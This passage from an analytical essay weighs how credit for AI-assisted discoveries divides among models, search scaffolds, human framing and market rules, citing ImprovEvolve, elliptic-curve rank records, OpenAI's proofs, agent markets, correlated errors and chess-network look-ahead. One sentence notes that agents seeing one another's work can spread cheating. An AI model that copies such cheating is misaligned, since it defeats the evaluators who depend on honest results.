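Researchers who report real discoveries almost never have such a table, and often one of the parts is somebody else's earlier result. The second autocorrelation inequality, one of the nine problems in the $20 experiments, is a good example. It concerns a constant, C₂, that is known to be at most 1. Every suitable function gives a lower bound on C₂, so progress means finding better functions. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) and Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026), in *ImprovEvolve*, between them list these records:

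| Lower bound on C₂ | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| 0.8892 | Mathematicians, before AlphaEvolve |
| 0.8962 | AlphaEvolve |
| 0.9015 | A later paper |
| 0.9414 | Two human researchers, Jaech and Joseph |
| 0.9610 | AlphaEvolve, in its second round of results |
| 0.9626 | A program from ImprovEvolve, edited by a person and started from AlphaEvolve's function |

In ImprovEvolve, the model writes three routines instead of a complete search program. One creates a starting solution, a second improves a solution, and a third disturbs it at random. A fixed procedure, based on the standard basin-hopping method, alternates the last two and keeps only improvements. Without human help, the best program reached 0.9512, below AlphaEvolve's record.

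A person then made three changes to the program. It now started at the resolution of the function it received and refined that function up to 1.6 million steps, it no longer erased very small steps, and it could run its optimizer for longer. Starting from AlphaEvolve's 50,000-step function, the edited program reached 0.96258, up from 0.96102, after 15 rounds of disturbing and improving the function.

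Kravatskiy and colleagues describe this as a collaboration in which the model supplied the core algorithm and the expert saw that the function needed much finer steps. That description is fair but incomplete, since AlphaEvolve's function supplied all but the last 0.0016 of the bound. Without the edits, the whole gain would probably disappear, because the original program worked with at most 32,768 steps and could not have represented its starting function properly. The gain would probably also disappear without AlphaEvolve's function. It is harder to guess whether the evolved program was necessary. Running a standard optimizer from the same function at the same fine resolution would help to show that.

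Gemini 3 Pro was also tested as a replacement for the person on another problem, packing 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. Its small edits to the program made the result slightly worse, increasing the side length from 3.9245 to 3.9270.

*ThetaEvolve* (2025) also describes an experiment that reused the starting program and prompt from AlphaEvolve's second round. The task was the first autocorrelation inequality, where a lower score is better. A model with only eight billion parameters reached 1.5068 after about 50 steps, beating the best human result of 1.5097 but not AlphaEvolve's 1.5032. The people who wrote the starting program and prompt deserve some of the credit for the small model's result.

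Elliptic curves show the same pattern over a longer period. These are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and a curve's *rank* is the number of independent starting points needed to generate its infinite families of solutions in fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. In August 2026, Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell used Anthropic's Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that they used a relatively simple prompt, but that both had extensive background in the subject and that the version of Claude was not public.

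The record rank is now 32. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* reported in November 2026 that searchers had found three curves of that rank. Samuel Li, a chip engineer and amateur number theorist who took part, estimated that they had searched roughly 10¹⁹ candidates. Relative to that number, a curve of rank 32 represents about 61 bits of selection. But the candidates were far from random equations. All the new record curves came from a technique Elkies introduced in 2006, which slices a particular kind of surface to obtain curves unusually likely to have high rank.

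Andrej Dujella, who keeps a table of the records, told Quanta Magazine that AI was "now a real participant in the search" but that a human had constructed the necessary geometric object two decades earlier. His page *Rank ≥ 32* credits one of the curves to Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li, and names no AI system. Li also found several more surfaces that work, so people were still improving the formulation during the search. Lewis Combes, who helped find another of the rank-32 curves, had half-expected a new record every week after August, as an advertisement for some unpublished general method, but that didn't happen. The records so far seem to come from a very large, AI-assisted search within a family of curves that a mathematician had identified.

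### Changing only who chooses the experiments

These cases would be easier to judge if someone had varied one contributor and held everything else constant. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this in *TasteVal* for what they call experimental research taste, the ability to design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. In each of eight machine learning tasks, a "Researcher" decides which experiments to run, and a "Coder", always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and reports the results. The Researcher can be a model or a human expert, and the Coder is not told which.

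Each run gets 40 hours on one graphics processor. If the best expert needs all 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison favored the humans. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used only the best human attempt on each task, but averaged the model's results over its runs. The model's advantage over a typical expert would probably be larger.

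Because the Coder is fixed, it is reasonable to credit the difference to the Researcher, but separating the roles could also hold a model back by hiding the code from it. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by letting Opus 4.8 play both roles. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when the roles were separate, a gap well within the noise.

To test how much the scoring function contributes, they also withheld it on four tasks, along with the validation data, and told the models only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the human baseline still had the scoring function. Still, about half of a model's apparent skill at choosing experiments may depend on people having already defined success.

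TasteVal's tasks are fixed, so it does not test how well a model chooses problems. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that in political economy the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 of the TasteVal submissions by novelty, and none contained a structural component new to the literature. So the multiplier mostly measures how well a model tunes and combines known methods, which is valuable but only part of a discovery.

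### What OpenAI disclosed about its proofs

The mathematical proofs that AI produced in 2026 are much harder to analyze, because outsiders can't vary any part of the system. On October 6, OpenAI released results on hundreds of open problems and described some of its methods in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of those groups with full solutions at 63%, which is about 6% of the problems the model received. OpenAI did not state in its announcement how many times the model tried each problem.

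*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate this very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens (pieces of text), which is too little for a swarm of thousands of agents. It is enough for one agent to try many approaches and abandon them in its written reasoning, so a simple scaffold does not rule out a lot of selection. Readers can't tell how much selection took place, because OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results.

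*Lean.* Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs. The announcement does not state whether the model used Lean while it was looking for proofs. OpenAI said it would add more formal versions as it obtained them, which suggests that for many results the Lean proof came afterwards. Lean deserves some credit for selection if it rejected failed attempts and the model tried again, because it was then part of an outer loop. If it only checked finished proofs, it confirmed that they were correct but did not contribute to the optimization.

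The three-hour average is a poor guide to one of the most important results, a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. OpenAI said that this result did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues took to mean that it needed far more than three hours of computing. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the zeta function, so there is little doubt about what the model proved. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which gives some of the credit to the mathematicians who developed those methods. When Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), experts had already unpacked this proof but not the other recent AI proofs.

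### Publishing only the best run

The number of attempts matters because a published success has been selected from among them. Suppose a laboratory announces that its model has proved a theorem but doesn't state how many runs it took. The announcement is consistent with a model that succeeds every time, and also with one that succeeds once in a thousand runs, if the laboratory made several thousand. Without the number of runs, a reader can rule out only a success rate of exactly zero. If the laboratory adds that one of 20 runs succeeded, the rate is probably between 0.1% and 25%, which is a wide range but excludes both extremes.

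When the number of attempts isn't published, people guess at it. In September, theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon, passed on a rumor that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get ten published solutions. Nobody has confirmed the figure, and the ten solutions alone are as consistent with 20 attempts as with 5,000.

OpenAI later disclosed the number of problems, which was a real improvement, but that number doesn't show how many times the model was run on each one. The model may solve the same 372 problems every time and never solve the others, or it may have about a 9% chance of solving each of the 4,000. In the second case, another run through the list would again solve around 370 problems, but only about 35 of them would be the same ones. Rerunning the model on a sample of the solved problems would show which description is closer.

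Reporting only the best run also distorts comparisons between systems. Kravatskiy and colleagues ran ImprovEvolve and a baseline three times each on the second autocorrelation inequality. The averages differed by 0.0064, but the best runs differed by only 0.0034, because the baseline varied more and its best run was further above its average than ImprovEvolve's was. They acknowledge that, apart from this test, their record results are the best of single runs.

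### Who deserves the credit

The argument for crediting the model is strongest when the scaffold is simple. If a single prompt to one agent produces a proof within a few hours, no archive or population contributed, so the ability must come largely from training. This is probably true of the October proofs, apart from the zeta function result, though the run counts are missing and selection among runs may have contributed.

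Others would credit the search. When there are 10¹⁹ curves to search, a person or a model contributes mainly by making the search faster or directing it to a better family of curves. Kravatskiy and colleagues designed ImprovEvolve on the same idea, intending classical methods to do most of the optimization.

Mathematicians who have worked with these systems tend to emphasize the people who framed the problem. Dujella's remark about Elkies's surface is one example. Georgiev, Terence Tao and their co-authors reported much the same from their work with AlphaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues' new formulation of the uncertainty inequality supports this view. The argument is weaker for the October proofs, because those problems were famous and mathematicians had stated them precisely long before.

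Credit can also go to the system as a whole. In the invented example, no part alone beat the record in more than 6% of runs, but all three together beat it in 90%. Most of that result comes from the combination, and any division of it into shares is partly a convention. Crediting the whole system seems the best way to describe ImprovEvolve's 0.96258, but it helps little in predicting what would happen if somebody replaced a part.

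Mathematicians also want someone to be responsible for a result, and dividing the credit doesn't ensure that anyone is. In September, an independent advisory group whose members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten published AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), after receiving more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. The group restated the norm that a paper's authors should understand its argument, check it and take full responsibility for it, and noted that people can now publish AI proofs without doing any of this. It also asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written after 32 mathematicians met in October, recommends crediting people for taking part in large collaborations and using formal proof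 to supplement existing practice.

### What a report of a discovery should state

A reader can judge where the credit belongs, at least roughly, if a report of a discovery gives a full account of the runs, their results and their costs, and also includes:

- how many problems the system attempted and when people decided to stop
- the prompts, starting programs and earlier solutions that the system received, and who produced them
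- every change people made along the way, shown line by line, as Kravatskiy and colleagues did for their edits
- how the published output was chosen, and whether a proof checker or other verifier scored attempts during the search or only checked the final one
- whether outsiders can use the same model and, if they can't, how often it succeeds when its developers run it again on problems it has already solved

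## Markets and groups of models that do better than their members

A group can produce a better result than any of its members could, and the improvement may come from the rules that combine their actions. Economists studied this in markets decades before anyone put language models into groups. A market works much like an outer loop, since it repeatedly collects offers from many traders and turns the compatible ones into trades.

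### Traders that bid at random

In a *double auction*, buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade happens whenever a bid meets an asking price. Most large financial exchanges work this way. In laboratory versions, the experimenter privately tells each buyer what a unit is worth to them and each seller what it costs, and traders keep the difference between that figure and the price. The market's *efficiency* is the traders' combined profit as a percentage of the most they could have earned together. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith showed that people in such markets soon settle near the price and quantity that economic theory predicts, even though each knows only their own figure. One explanation is that people are intelligent and want to make money.

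Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested that explanation by replacing people with programs that picked their prices at random. They set up five markets with different supply and demand. In one version, the programs could name any price in the allowed range. In another they also chose at random but could not trade at a loss, so a buyer never bid more than the unit was worth to it and a seller never asked for less than its cost. Business students traded in the same five markets. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reviews the experiment and its average efficiencies:

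| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.7% | 48.8% | 86.0% | 78.3% |
| Random, no losses allowed | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 98.2% | 97.1% | 98.7% |
| Students | 99.7% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 90.2% | 97.6% |

Barring losses raised the average by 20 points. Putting people in place of the constrained programs lowered it by one.

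The constraint works because it makes random bids depend on the buyers' values. A buyer who values a unit at 150 bids anywhere from 0 to 150, and one who values it at 80 bids anywhere from 0 to 80, so the first outbids the second about 73% of the time. Units therefore tend to go to the buyers who value them most and, for the same reason, to come from the sellers with the lowest costs. With the constraint, every trade adds to total profit, whereas without it the programs make many trades in which a unit costs the seller more than it is worth to the buyer, which reduces the total.

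Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction and not from the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning. They counted the no-loss constraint as part of the market. One could equally call it a minimal kind of good sense in the traders, and then the members contribute a little more. Either way, no trader compares ways of allocating the goods or represents efficiency as a goal. (Whether such a market has preferences of its own is a separate question.)

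The result also depends on a trading rule whose importance had gone unnoticed. In Gode and Sunder's design, each trade cancels all outstanding offers and everyone draws new random prices. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the experiment and traced its outcome to this rule. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removed the rule and found that barring losses was no longer enough to make the market efficient. Traders that learned then did much better than random ones, whereas under the original rules learning had made things slightly worse. How much the traders' intelligence matters therefore depends on the rules they trade under. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, similarly writes that some market outcomes are robust to trader intelligence and others are sensitive to it.

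### An economy of prompts

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, used a market to organize language-model agents. All the agents run on the same model, whose weights never change. Each agent consists of two prompts, a fixed bid and some virtual money. One prompt determines whether the agent should act in the current situation, and the other tells it what to do. The market works like this:

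1. Every agent that judges the situation suitable enters an auction, and the highest bidder acts.
2. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The first agent to act pays the system.
3. Whichever agent acts last collects the reward for the task.
4. All agents pay a periodic rent, and the system deletes those that run out of money.
5. New agents take their place. Some are slightly altered copies of a rich agent, which Qi and colleagues call exploitation. Others are corrected versions of a bankrupt one, which they call exploration.
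6. Each new agent gets a bid slightly above its highest competitor's, so it wins at least one auction and the system can test it.

Suppose a planner bids 10, an executor bids 14 and a checker bids 15, and the finished task earns a reward of 20. The planner pays 10 and receives 14 from the executor, for a profit of 4. The executor makes 1 and the checker makes 5. If the task fails, the checker loses 15 and the other two keep their profits. But a checker that keeps losing goes bankrupt, and then nobody pays the executor, so the executor takes the loss, and after it the planner.

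No agent has to work out what its contribution is worth. Agents that bid too much go bankrupt. Those that bid too little make money, and their copies enter with slightly higher bids. Qi and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, the surviving bids end up close to the value of acting. With further assumptions, each payment also reflects the agent's marginal contribution given the agents that had already acted, whereas a Shapley value would average the marginal contribution over all possible orders.

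The idea goes back to the computer scientist Eric Baum, who in 1996 proposed a model of the mind as a "laissez-faire economy of idiots". *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) tested a version called the Hayek Machine on block-stacking puzzles, and it learned to solve more complex ones than any earlier learning program had. Each agent was a simple rule that paired a condition with an action. Qi and colleagues replaced the rules with prompts. They kept the bids fixed because that worked best, and Baum had found that adjustable bids could lead to speculative bubbles.

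Qi and colleagues tested which market rules mattered by removing them one at a time on financial questions about company filings. Each market agent could use only one of four tools, while the single agent could use all four.

| System | Average accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Full market | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No exploration | 26.0% | 40.0% |
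| No exploitation | 33.5% | 60.0% |

The auction, the most market-like part, added 4.5 points on average, while exploitation added 19 and exploration 26.5. Without either kind of replacement, the market did worse than the single agent. Most of the market's advantage therefore seems to come from varying and selecting prompts, much as an evolutionary coding agent varies and selects programs.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, agents that could write only short answers averaged 43.9%, below the 51.9% that the same model scored working alone without that limit. The headline result, a rise from 15.9% to 57.0%, came from the best run. Changing the size of the rent or the rewards lowered the average to between 39.0% and 41.8%.

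The evidence that the market beats plain sampling is stronger. On a task of cutting data transfer costs, the market's solutions cost 673 on average over three attempts, while a best-of-n baseline with several agents but no market selection reached 999. Qi and colleagues also added an agent with all four tools to the financial market to see whether it would take over. Its population grew briefly and then shrank back to one agent, while some of the one-tool specialists grew to between five and eight agents.

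The market also used computation for practice tasks, which an untrained single agent did not. John (2026) reports in *Building an Economy of AI Minds* that the researchers plan to compare three uses of the same computing budget: training a stronger model, giving one model more computation per problem, and dividing the work among a larger group. Until they do, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the market and how much from the extra computation.

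### When the members limit the group

A market of more capable traders can be less efficient than a market of less capable ones. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated Smith's double auction with 22 language-model traders, all running on the same model in each experiment. Average efficiency ranged from 36% to 91%, depending on the model and the round. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 mini, did best, improving to 91% by the last round, while the larger GPT-5.4 never got above 67%. GPT-5.4 traders often improved their offers by only one cent at a time, and many profitable trades never happened. Holding out for a better price can be sensible for one trader, but if everyone does it, the group earns less.

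Gode and Sunder's random programs reached at least 97% efficiency, but the comparison is only rough because Struski and colleagues used a persistent order book and let traders accept losses.

Other markets work only if the members can reason about one another. In a *prediction market*, traders buy and sell shares that pay 1 if the answer to a question turns out to be yes, so the price serves as the group's estimate of the probability. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave three language-model traders private clues that together settled the answer. An automatic market maker set the prices, so no trader had to wait for a partner.

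In the simplest version, each trader sees one yes-or-no signal, and the answer is yes if at least two of the three signals are yes. If the first trader sees a yes, they should move the price to 0.75, the chance that at least one of the other signals is also yes. The second trader can infer the first signal from that price and, if their own signal is also yes, should move the price to 1.

The hardest version is a form of the logic puzzle in which people can see everyone's hat but their own. Each trader sees two of the three signals, and the answer is yes only if exactly two are yes. All three are yes, so the answer is no. The first trader sees two yeses but can't tell what the third signal is, so it should set the price at 0.5. The second also sees two yeses and should leave the price there. The third should then realize that the signal it can't see must be yes, because otherwise the second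 trader would have known the answer and moved the price.

In theory, fully rational traders would reach the right answer in all the versions. Galanis found that the median market's probability for the right answer was almost 1 in the two easier versions, 0.73 in the third and 0.5 in the hardest, no better than chance. Traders with higher benchmark scores did better on average. Their typical market was rarely better, but fewer of their markets ended with a price that put almost all the probability on the wrong answer.

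Galanis repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the strongest models then available. In the second-easiest version, all 144 markets ended close to the right answer, up from 69% with the earlier models. In the hardest version, only 17% did, compared with 19% before. The stronger models failed differently, though. The share of confidently wrong markets fell from 30% to 10%, and the share that stayed near 0.5 rose from 38% to 66%.

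Galanis also let traders post public comments, gave them more rounds, and told some of them what earlier markets had shown. None of this reliably improved accuracy. The changes were fairly small, since the pricing rule stayed the same throughout, but the results suggest that the traders' reasoning limited accuracy in the hardest version.

### Members that make the same mistakes

A majority vote is one of the simplest ways to combine a group's answers. If 11 voters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 92% of the time. With 101 voters, it is right more than 99.99% of the time. Copies of the same language model make a poor group for this because they tend to fail on the same questions.

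Suppose N forecasters are equally accurate, and ρ is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. If the errors are independent, averaging the forecasts divides the variance of the error by N. If they are correlated, the result is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times larger, because each forecaster's error overlaps with those of the N − 1 others. The group is therefore worth only

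effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) traces the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, who used it in 1965 for surveys, where people sampled from the same place often give similar answers.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured an error correlation of 0.70 between agents running on the same model. Ten such agents are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70) = 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ:

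| Correlation (ρ) | Effective number, 10 members | Effective number, 1,000 members | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

A market of ten agents answered 67.6% of the questions correctly, while a single agent answered 70.2%. The difference is within the margin of error, but trading clearly produced no gain. Accuracy stayed flat as the number of agents rose from 5 to 40.

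Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference training, which teaches a model to favor the answers raters prefer. In one family of models, preference training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Pairing different models lowered it to about 0.40. Begin and colleagues tested mainly small models on a single set of questions, chosen because people often get them wrong, which may have made the correlations unusually high.

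Correlated errors also limit groups of models outside markets. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language-model judges was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Using different models helps, but perhaps less as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Letting agents see one another's work can make them even more alike and can spread both cheating and honest mistakes.

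The effective number measures how much the members' errors cancel out, not how often the group is right. In an invented example, each voter is right 90% of the time on three quarters of the questions, and 10% of the time on the rest because of a shared misconception. Each voter is right 70% of the time overall, and the correlation between voters' errors is about 0.57. A majority of 11 is right 75% of the time, and adding voters doesn't improve that, because most of them share the misconception. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as a committee grows, its error rate approaches the share of questions on which its members are more likely to be wrong than right. If there are no such questions, voting still converges on the truth, but more slowly.

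The same 11 members can do much better under a different rule. Suppose a perfect verifier checks every answer and accepts a correct one if there is one. On the questions with the misconception, at least one of the 11 is right about 69% of the time, so the group's overall accuracy rises from 75% to 92%. Without a verifier, adjusting the vote may still help. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 language models to show that, when errors are correlated, the best threshold for accepting an answer can differ from the best one for independent voters.

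### Changing the rules and the members separately

To decide whether the institution deserves the credit, someone has to hold the members fixed and change the rules, then hold the rules fixed and change the members. Gode and Sunder did both when they compared random programs with and without the no-loss constraint, and constrained programs with students. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, did it more fully with language models. Four buyers and four sellers, with the same values and costs each time, traded under five sets of rules:

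- *Call market:* everyone submits a sealed offer, and a fixed procedure matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices.
- *Posted offers:* sellers name prices and buyers accept one or pass.
- *Posted bids:* buyers name prices and sellers accept one or pass.
- *Double auction:* traders arrive in random order and can accept a standing offer, make one or pass.
- *Bargaining:* buyers and sellers meet in random pairs, and each makes one proposal.

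The table gives the average efficiency over ten markets of five periods each:

| Rules | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3% | 98.2% | 63.8% | 100.0% | 88.6% |
| Posted offers | 68.2% | 74.8% | 54.8% | 68.2% | 66.5% |
| Posted bids | 68.0% | 85.8% | 51.1% | 59.8% | 66.2% |
| Double auction | 80.4% | 89.1% | 81.4% | 35.2% | 71.5% |
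| Bargaining | 54.4% | 57.1% | 33.2% | 81.0% | 56.4% |

Each column is a model and each row is a set of market rules. Gemini was the best of the four models in the call market and in bargaining, but by far the worst in the double auction, so testing it under only one set of rules could have made it look like either the best or the worst.

The rules account for about 32% of the variation among these 20 averages, and the model accounts for about 22%. The remaining 46% comes from particular pairings of the two and from chance differences between runs. How much a set of rules contributes therefore often depends on the members. The call market comes closest to deserving credit on its own, since three of the four models reached more than 90% with it. In that market, a short piece of code compares the offers and decides who trades, so the traders need to do little more than make reasonable offers.

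The same comparison makes the results of Economy of Minds look less dramatic. Qi and colleagues ran their market on MATH with two models. With Llama 3.1 8B, the best run reached 57.0%, while the model alone scored 51.9%. With Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 45.1% and 44.3%. The group built on the better model also scored higher. In these tests, the market seems mostly to have recovered ability that the models had lost to short limits on answer length.

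Two more baselines make such a test more informative. The first replaces the members with the weakest ones that can still take part, such as random bidders in a market or a much smaller model on a mathematics problem. If the result holds up, it probably comes mostly from the rules. The second, as with search loops, gives a single member the same budget as the whole group, including what the group used for practice.

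## Looking for search inside the model

A single model with a whole group's budget might use it to compare alternatives, or it might not need to because training has already made good answers likely. *Direct optimization* means finding an answer by comparing candidates against an objective when the question arrives. *Amortized optimization* means producing a good answer straight away, using what was learned from earlier search or training. The term comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means spreading it over time. Here, most of the computation is done once, in advance, and benefits every later use.

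*Tutorial on Amortized Optimization* describes methods that learn to predict the solutions to a family of similar problems, which can be many orders of magnitude faster than solving each one from scratch. A post from the AI safety company Conjecture applies the same distinction to AI systems, separating those that assess specific courses of action before choosing one from those that have learned a mapping from situations to actions.

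### Why behavior rarely settles the question

A neural network's behavior may not show whether it is searching, because a large enough collection of learned rules can reproduce the choices of a search on almost any test. Similarly, a driver who is new to a city compares routes on a map, while one who has lived there for years just sets off, and on most days they take the same road. Even closing that road may not reveal the difference, because the experienced driver has probably met the closure before and remembers the detour.

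Testing a model on unfamiliar inputs can rule out memorization, but it doesn't by itself show that the model searches. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested chess networks on 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in training. The networks can't have memorized the solutions, but they may have used rules of thumb, which also work on new positions.

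A process that searches should do better with more time, so giving a model extra time is a better test. Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that its network walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it extra computation, and that training rewards this. This looks like planning, but *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) points out that other mechanisms could produce similar behavior. The test also doesn't work on networks that do the same amount of computation on every input, as most chess networks do.

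### Go and chess with the search taken away

Games are the clearest case because the search is often a separate program that engineers can switch off. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* describes doing this with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A separate *Monte Carlo tree search* follows possible continuations one at a time, favoring moves that have led to good positions so far and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. The network evaluates the new position at the end of each continuation, and the search updates the average value of the moves that led there. The program is most likely to play the moves that the search visited most.

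With five seconds per move, the full program had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means about a 75% chance of winning. A player that skipped the search and always took the network's most probable move had a rating of 3,055. Taken literally, the gap of 2,130 points means odds of more than 100,000 to 1 in favor of the full program. The network was still a strong player by itself, rated close to the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which used search and had a rating of 3,144.

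Ruoss and colleagues made a similar comparison for two chess programs, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, in a tournament among the programs they tested:

| Program | Network's most probable move | Best-rated position one move ahead | Tree search, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Rating the position after every legal move is already a small search, and it adds 126 to 215 points. Looking further ahead adds another 440 to 478.

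The same paper is best known for a network that plays chess "without search". Ruoss and colleagues trained it on about 15 billion move evaluations from Stockfish, a conventional engine that examines many positions. The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against people in fast games on the website Lichess. Its rating against other programs was only 2,299.

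"Without search" needs qualification. For each move, a program has the network rate every legal move, typically about 30, and plays the one with the highest rating, which is an outer loop one move deep. In overwhelmingly won positions, many moves got the top rating, and the program sometimes wandered without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues therefore had Stockfish choose the move when the top five all rated above 99%, so a search engine helped finish some of the wins.

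Small networks trained to name the best move directly solved 65.7% of a set of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for networks of the same size that rated every move. Most of that gap seems to come from training data, since rating every move provides far more examples per position.

A larger model can do all of this in one call. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2.7-billion-parameter model of the kind used for language, but trained only on text about games. The model lists the value of every legal move and then names its choice. Its estimated chess rating was 2,923 alone, 2,988 with a tree search of 100 simulations around it, and 3,209 with 2,000 simulations. Schultz and colleagues caution that the ratings with search are rough, because those versions are too slow for the fast games the scale is based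 on.

Search added far less here than in AlphaGo Zero. The two rating scales aren't comparable and the searches differed in size, but search probably also helps less when the network already plays very well.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

A network that plays well in one pass might still run something like a search in its layers. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such a search in the part of Leela that chooses moves, without the outer tree search. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, because these were the most likely to need calculation.

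Their main method was *activation patching*. Activations are the numbers a network computes in its layers as it processes an input. Patching copies some of them from a run on one input into a run on another, to find out which ones the output depends on. Jenner and colleagues altered a small detail of each position, such as one piece, and copied the activations for one square at a time. Leela depended unusually heavily on the square where the player's next move would land, after the opponent's reply. Overwriting that square in a middle layer cut the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13% on average. Overwriting the most important of the ordinary squares would have cut it only to about 37%.

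They also trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the player's next move from the model's activations, and it was 92% accurate. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe was not working out the answer by itself.

They also found one attention head, a component that moves information between squares, that often carried information from the square of the later move back to the square of the immediate one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that single connection to zero had an effect equivalent to cutting a 50% probability to 18% or less.

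This is good evidence of look-ahead, at least in sharp tactical positions. It isn't yet evidence of search, because Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the network compares alternative lines, using 609 puzzles with two roughly equal options. Disrupting the later square of one line often made the network more likely to start the other. That fits a comparison between the two, but the two opening moves shared most of the probability, so weakening one would tend to strengthen the other even if the network evaluated each separately. Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves, but acknowledged that the experiments could not separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

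A network can also find the right move by look-ahead and not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised late 2026) read off the move Leela would choose if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer gave the solution but the final output did not. The signs of look-ahead were present in these puzzles too, but the last layers shifted towards safer play.

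To test whether that shift was responsible, they used *steering*, which adds a chosen direction to the activations. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%.

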